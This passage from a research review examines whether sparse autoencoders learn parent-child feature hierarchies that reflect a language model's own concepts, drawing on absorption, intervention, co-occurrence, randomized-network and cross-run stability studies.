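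AG-SAE's links are more reliable than those in Luo and colleagues' design, but they cover much less of the dictionary. AG-SAE gave parents to 7,091 latents, while Luo and colleagues' rule gives parents to 80% of the latents in the three wider dictionaries, or about 22,900. If the sampled rates hold for all of these latents, about 5,100 in AG-SAE and about 11,700 in Luo and colleagues' design have parents that pass every check.

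### Low absorption with unreliable links

The Tree SAE had the least absorption and the smallest share of valid links. Bias in the prediction check can't fully explain the small share, because only 23% of the links passed the check on meaning. Shen and colleagues' version may be weaker than the original, which *Tree SAE* tested mainly on GPT-2 Small. *SAEBench* and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption at a low L0, so the version's lower L0 (41 instead of 50) should have hurt its absorption score, although Shen and colleagues suggest it helped.

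Absorption and link quality more likely depend on different parts of the design. The nested loss keeps general latents active, which lowers absorption whether or not the links make sense. The links depend on which parent had room for a dead latent, and the gate then gives every parent–child pair full coverage. A Tree SAE made the latent for time words the parent of a latent for "Republican" and "Democrat".

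Researchers who want general latents with few gaps could therefore still choose a Tree SAE. But absorption scores don't show whether the parent–child links are correct, in Tree SAEs or in the other designs, so researchers have to test the links directly.

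## Does the learned hierarchy match the model's own?

Suppose an SAE links a "punctuation" latent to a "comma" latent. The link describes how the language model organizes concepts only if four things are true:

1. The model represents the general concept separately from its instances.
2. The link reflects this relation, and not just the fact that the two concepts turn up in the same texts.
3. The link comes from the model's activations, and not from a tree built into the dictionary.
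4. Another training run would find the link again.

Most studies test one or two of these, so the evidence comes from several models and kinds of dictionary.

### General concepts and their instances

For spelling, the "short" ablation is good evidence that the model has a separate general concept, because it used the same first-letter direction for "short" as for other S words. For categories of things, *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* has the most detailed evidence, covering places, research topics, people, organizations and organisms in the intermediate layers of four Llama and Qwen models.

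For the prompt "Osaka is part of", the method approximates the model's computation of the answer with a linear map from the representation of "Osaka" to that of "Japan". Running the map backwards turns the representation of "Japan" into a direction that should identify Japanese cities. For places, the maps came from examples in Europe, the Americas and Oceania, and the test used examples from Asia and Africa.

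In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions identified the right parent for 52% to 93% of test items, depending on the domain. Directions made by averaging a parent's children did so for 29% to 47%. A parent's direction therefore seems to be more than a summary of its children, although an average also contains whatever else the children have in common.

The directions also affected the model's answers. Subtracting the "India" direction and adding the "Japan" direction made the model place Silvassa, an Indian city, in Japan. Edits like this worked in 35% to 67% of cases. In one failure, the model still called LeBron James a basketball player after an edit towards "tennis player".

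The study kept only items that the model could answer, and the parent was the answer to every prompt. A model might infer that Osaka is in Japan when a prompt requires it, without representing "Japan" every time "Osaka" appears. An SAE trained on ordinary text can learn a general "Japan" latent only if the model also represents the concept when processing that text.

Zhang tried a different intervention in *HiPACE*, using Pythia-160M and WordNet noun families, such as "fruit" with "apple", "banana" and "pear". Zhang added a direction to the residual stream at layer 6 and measured how much more the model favored the name of the correct parent category.

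| Change at layer 6 | Median shift towards the parent category |
|---|---|
| Add the parent's direction | +0.0523 |
| Add a child's direction | +0.0523 |
| Add the parent's direction, reversed | −0.0474 |
| Add a random direction | −0.0003 |
| Remove the parent's direction | −0.0086 |

The directions clearly matter, since random ones did almost nothing and reversing the parent's direction reversed the effect. But the parent's direction worked no better than a child's. In Park and colleagues' geometry, a child's direction is the parent's plus a perpendicular part of its own. If the two parts are equally long, a child direction of length one contains only 0.71 of the parent's, so we might expect it to produce a shift of about 0.037. The equal shifts could mean that the two directions were nearly the same, or that the child's own part also pushes the model toward the category name.

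Zhang concludes that the effect belongs to a subspace shared by the family rather than to a distinct parent unit. Distinguishing the two would require removing the parent's part from the child's direction and then testing each part alone. The effects are also small. A shift of 0.05 raises the odds by about 5%, and removing the parent's direction had even less effect, so the model may not depend on that direction.

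### Kinship or co-occurrence?

HiPACE's main test examines the dictionaries of public TopK SAEs for Pythia-160M. Zhang's formula gives the sparsity penalty at which a parent's latent should replace its children's, collapsing the family into one direction. This threshold should be lower for families whose members differ little. Zhang scored how well the decoder directions matched each family's shared direction, then subtracted the average score for its individual members. Zhang predicted that this gap would correlate negatively with the family's threshold.

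Zhang chose the exact measure using 50 discovery families, then froze the whole procedure and applied it to new families, excluding parent categories already used. The correlations below hold family size constant.

| Layer | Discovery families | New families |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.681 | −0.605 (75 families) |
| 11 | −0.933 | −0.914 (41 families) |

As a control, Zhang shuffled the members between families 500 times. None of the shuffled sets matched the real families' correlations, so the result depends on which words belong together.

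Freezing the procedure makes the result more credible, but Zhang had tried another measure first. That measure, which was preregistered, counted how often a single latent was the strongest for a family's members. Zhang predicted a correlation of −0.6 or lower but found +0.41, mostly because of differences in family size. The replacement uses the average of a family's activations at layer 6 and their main axis of variation at layer 11. When the average was used at layer 11 as well, the real families were not clearly different from the shuffled ones.

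The shuffling also doesn't test the main alternative explanation, which is that the result reflects words appearing in the same contexts rather than belonging to the same category. Apples, bananas and pears belong to one category, but they also appear in the same recipes and shopping lists, so swapping in "hammer" and "sparrow" removes both connections. Zhang acknowledges that the controls don't jointly match word frequency, lexical similarity or depth in the hierarchy.

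Nava and Wyart give a reason to take co-occurrence seriously. Their co-occurrence formula, which reproduced the near-orthogonality of parents and children, also predicts that the main axes of variation among word vectors separate broad branches first and finer ones later. In a small hierarchy of organisms, one axis separates animals from plants, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. They found this order in vectors from word2vec, a simple method that builds word vectors from co-occurrence, and in the vectors that Gemma 2B uses to score its next token. The match was much weaker when they shuffled the words in the hierarchies.

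But this theory is about how the hierarchy arises, and a model that learned "bird" from co-occurrence may still represent and use that concept. The theory also covers fixed word vectors, not activations that depend on context, and the tests of it leave out words that are ambiguous within the chosen vocabulary.

Co-occurrence is a bigger problem when interpreting a particular link. "Nest" appears near "bird" about as naturally as "robin" does, but a nest is not a kind of bird. Checking meaning, as in the AG-SAE comparison, helps catch links that reflect only co-occurrence.

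A learned hierarchy can reflect the model's own organization without making sense as a taxonomy. In an SAE for CLIP, Grandien and colleagues found a "pool" latent whose children included swimming pools and billiards tables. These rarely appear in the same image, so co-occurrence in images can't easily explain the link. CLIP learned from images with captions, and the shared word probably brought them together. The link does seem to reflect CLIP's own organization, even though it follows a coincidence of English rather than a category.

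### Structure that the dictionary imposes

If links came only from a dictionary's built-in tree, SAEs without one should yield no sensible hierarchy. Grandien and colleagues tested this on images. They trained six kinds of SAE, each with about 6,144 latents, on the outputs of CLIP and DINOv2 (a model trained on images alone) and on Gemma 4 E2B's activations for image patches.

For five of the designs, they inferred links with their activation coverage rule and discarded top-level latents with fewer than five descendants. For Muchane and colleagues' design, they used the stored tree. They then scored each hierarchy on a separate set of images, using activation coverage, activation dominance (whether the parent fires at least as strongly as the child) and five other measures:

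- **Coherence.** How similar are the images on which a latent fires? Specific concepts should score higher than general ones.
- **Abstractness.** In what share of links is the child more specific than its parent, judged by coherence?
- **Sibling similarity.** Do the children of one parent fire on similar images?
- **Refinement.** When a parent fires, how often does at least one child fire too?
- **Correlation.** Does a parent fire more strongly when its strongest child does?

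Where possible, they compared the scores with random baselines, such as 50% for abstractness. They also applied the first three measures to ImageNet's human-built hierarchy of object classes. By the abstractness measure, the child was more specific than its parent in 94% of the links, so that measure seems reasonable.

The table gives the size of each hierarchy for CLIP, averaged over three training runs.

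| Design | Latents included | Parents | Latents at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| Separate groups of latents (EWG-SAE) | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Bussmann and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Zaigrajew and colleagues' Matryoshka SAE | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| Muchane and colleagues' design | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit SAE | 0 | 0 | 0 |

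The plain TopK SAE gives the best evidence here that parent-child links can come from the activations themselves, because nothing in its training refers to levels. A third of its latents still formed a hierarchy, and it scored well on abstractness and sibling similarity. The coverage rule doesn't guarantee a good abstractness score. Although a parent usually fires on a wider range of images than its child, the rule gave roughly random abstractness for Bussmann and colleagues' design.

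The TopK SAE did worse on firing strength. Dominance and correlation were low, and parents often fired without any of their children. In every design, some parents fired more weakly as their children fired more strongly. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, a graded form of what Chanin and colleagues call partial absorption. Choosing links by coverage doesn't filter it out.

Muchane and colleagues' design showed the opposite pattern. Its tree ensured that parents fired with their children, but abstractness was close to zero, meaning that the children were almost never more specific than their parents. One parent represented kitchens and living rooms, but its children had no clear connection to either. Muchane and colleagues did find a sensible "marriage" family in Gemma 2 2B. That SAE was much larger and learned from text, so the image version may just be weak. The image result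 still shows that a stored tree can look consistent without being meaningful.

The depth of the hierarchy also depended heavily on the SAE's design. Zaigrajew and colleagues' SAE placed 1,147 latents at the third level or below for CLIP, 315 for DINOv2 and 588 for Gemma. For Bussmann and colleagues' SAE, the counts were 2, 0 and 14. If depth were mainly a property of the model, two SAEs for the same model shouldn't differ this much. Some of the extra depth may come from duplicate latents. In Zaigrajew and colleagues' hierarchy for CLIP, about 1,700 latents had a sibling that fired on largely the same images.

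Grandien and colleagues conclude that SAE features can form meaningful hierarchies, but that these are mostly shallow and features at different levels fire inconsistently with one another. They suggest that an SAE with consistent parent and child features could be more useful than a sparser one without them. Their measures rely on similarity between image embeddings instead of human judgment, and the results may not carry over to text.

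### Dictionaries for untrained networks

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so any hierarchy an SAE finds in it must come from the input data, the network's architecture or the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) fitted TopK SAEs to trained and randomized versions of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, and they tested how well the description predicted where the latent fired. For the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped.

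In the trained models, latents in later layers fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the randomized models, latents at every layer stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A random network can produce a "short" latent because it gives "short" a similar activation each time. If its input vectors are random too, there is no reason for its activations for "short" and "snake" to have anything in common. General latents are therefore better evidence of learning than specific ones.

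*Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found little similarity between latents from randomized models and latents from trained ones. The remaining similarity is consistent with simple single-token latents.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* kept the trained language models but made part of the SAE random. In one version, the decoder directions had to stay close to their random starting points, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. In others, the decoder or encoder directions stayed fixed at their random starting values. These restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 on sparse probing, compared with 0.72.

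Labels alone are weak evidence that a learned hierarchy matches the model's own. A latent can fire on a recognizable concept even if its decoder direction is mostly random, so finding a "bird" latent above an "owl" latent doesn't establish that the dictionary has found the model's directions for either.

None of these experiments linked latents into a hierarchy. Applying the same linking rule to a trained and a randomized network would show how many links depend on what the model learned. Part of the answer is already known for gated designs, because their gates guarantee full coverage even for a randomized network.

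### Agreement between training runs

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. For Pythia-160M, two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each shared only 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with about 131,000 latents each shared 30%.

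Training more SAEs reduced the share of unmatched latents only slowly. With nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one of them still had no match in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents were easy to interpret, such as one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

Absorption is probably not the main reason. Letting more latents fire usually reduces absorption, but in these experiments it also reduced the overlap between runs. Paulo and Belrose found no absorption in the SAEs they trained, although they note that the test was developed mostly for the residual stream, and their SAEs were trained on the output of a different part of the model. They regard an SAE as one useful way to divide up activations, not a list of the features a model really uses.

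In *Position*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply that good agreement is possible with the right design and training. They paired latents in a similar way and averaged the cosine similarities, which gave about 0.80 for TopK SAEs on a language model. This average conflicts less with the 30% and 42% than it seems to, because those figures count shared latents. For example, if 60% of pairs had a similarity of 0.95 and the other 40% had 0.575, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% of latents would count as shared.

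Song and colleagues also give conditions under which two runs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the latents. The SAE must reconstruct every input perfectly using exactly k latents. No two combinations of k latents may produce the same vector, and the data must contain a particular set of examples. Real SAEs don't reconstruct perfectly, and hierarchical data may lack some of the required examples because a child never appears without its parent.

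Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on layer 7 of GPT-2 and compared only decoder directions, which is a looser test than Paulo and Belrose's. On average, a latent reappeared in 75% of the other runs. About 52% of latents were stable (reappearing in at least 95% of runs), and about 10% were unstable (reappearing in at most 5%). The stable share fell sharply for SAEs trained on a randomly initialized GPT-2, so stability depends on what the model has learned.

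The stable latents mattered more for reconstruction and for predicting the next token. They also fired more often, on 0.44% of tokens compared with 0.18%. Parents should therefore be more likely to be stable, since they fire at least as often as their children. But the unstable latents more often represented surface features of text. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions and in 11% of those for stable latents. Much of the evidence on absorption comes from spelling, so researchers should check that the latents in those studies recur.

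Together, the unstable latents from one run covered nearly the same subspace as those from another, so they weren't simply noise. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with 100 artificial features in 32 dimensions, placing 20 of the features in a shared plane. The SAEs found the plane each time but divided it up differently, so latents for those 20 features reappeared only about 25% of the time. A family of related concepts could behave the same way. That would fit HiPACE's interventions, where the family's subspace had an effect but the parent's direction was not special.

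A parent-child link can recur in another run only if both of its latents do. If each latent recurred independently in 75% of runs, both would recur in 56%. With Paulo and Belrose's 42%, both would recur in 18%. The true rate could be higher, because related latents may tend to recur together. Grandien and colleagues report that their hierarchies were stable across three runs, but they compared properties such as size and depth. Two hierarchies can each contain about 2,120 latents and still have different links.

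Some SAE designs learn more consistent latents across training runs than others. In Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison, 81% of latents were stable in a ReLU SAE with an L1 penalty and an L0 of 62. At an L0 of 64, 72% were stable in HierarchicalTopK, which trains one dictionary at several levels of sparsity, and 52% in an ordinary TopK SAE. The more stable SAEs reconstructed activations less well. Gerasimov and colleagues also pooled latents from several SAEs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained briefly from there. The resulting dictionary was more stable than an ordinary one and reconstructed activations about as well. Researchers could select parent–child links in the same way.

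### Absorption and the storage of frequent words

A gap in a general latent, described so far as a flaw in the dictionary, could also be partly accurate if the model processes a frequent word as a unit instead of as one more case of a general rule.

The model receives "short" as a single token, and that token's input vector can already include information about its first letter. We can't tell from the vector alone whether the model treats "starts with S" and whatever is specific to "short" as two concepts or one.

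Zhang and colleagues defend a version of this view, in which absorption is an overlap between two concepts that the model really has. Across their SAEs, the absorption rate correlated strongly with how often another latent associated with the letter fired in place of the main one (0.95), but only weakly with how often the main latent missed a token (0.15). This supports their claim that absorption is a replacement and not just a failure to fire, but it doesn't show that the model makes the same replacement.

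Word frequency in the SAE's training data can also affect which latents it learns. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that the most common tokens each get their own latent, while less common tokens share latents. It attributes this to an imbalance in the training data, since an SAE reduces its total error most by reconstructing common inputs well. A latent for "short" may therefore exist because the word is common in the SAE's training data, whether or not the language model treats it specially.

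In the clearest cases, the evidence suggests that the dictionary is the main cause of the gaps. The gap at "Lily", for example, appeared when only the dictionary changed. But Zhang and colleagues traced the gaps for Indonesian verbs to the model itself.

### Separating an artifact from a property of the model

To tell the two explanations apart, an experiment has to change only the dictionary or only the model, or compare cases where the explanations predict different results.

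| Experiment | Expected if the pattern is an artifact | Expected if it belongs to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain the SAE on text in which "short" is rare | The gap at "short" closes | The gap remains |
| Change the SAE's width or L0 | Gaps and links move | They stay in place |
| Train the same SAE on a randomized network | Similar links appear | The links disappear |
| Remove only the parent's part of a child's direction | Little effect on behavior | The same effect as for the parent's other children |
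| Compare true children with other words that appear near the parent equally often | Both are linked to the parent | Mainly the true children are linked |

The first experiment would address frequent words most directly. If "short" were rare enough in the SAE's training data, the SAE would no longer have a separate latent for it that could absorb the first-letter feature. If the general first-letter latent still failed to fire on "short", that would suggest that the model encodes the letter differently for that word. The language model itself must stay the same, because training it on different text could change how it stores the word.

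A link between features can belong to the model even if the gap that hides it is an artifact of the dictionary. For "short", the gap is an artifact if changing the dictionary removes it, but the ablation suggests that the model has the underlying link. An SAE can therefore distort a hierarchy that exists in the model.

Agreement between training runs isn't enough to show that the learned hierarchy matches the model's own. Absorption lowers the training loss whatever the SAE's starting weights, so independent runs may well reproduce the same gap in where the parent feature fires. A parent-child link that appears in only one run is weak evidence about the model, and even one that appears in every run could come from the loss the runs share. The evidence is stronger if the link also appears in SAEs trained with a different loss and disappears when the model's weights are random.
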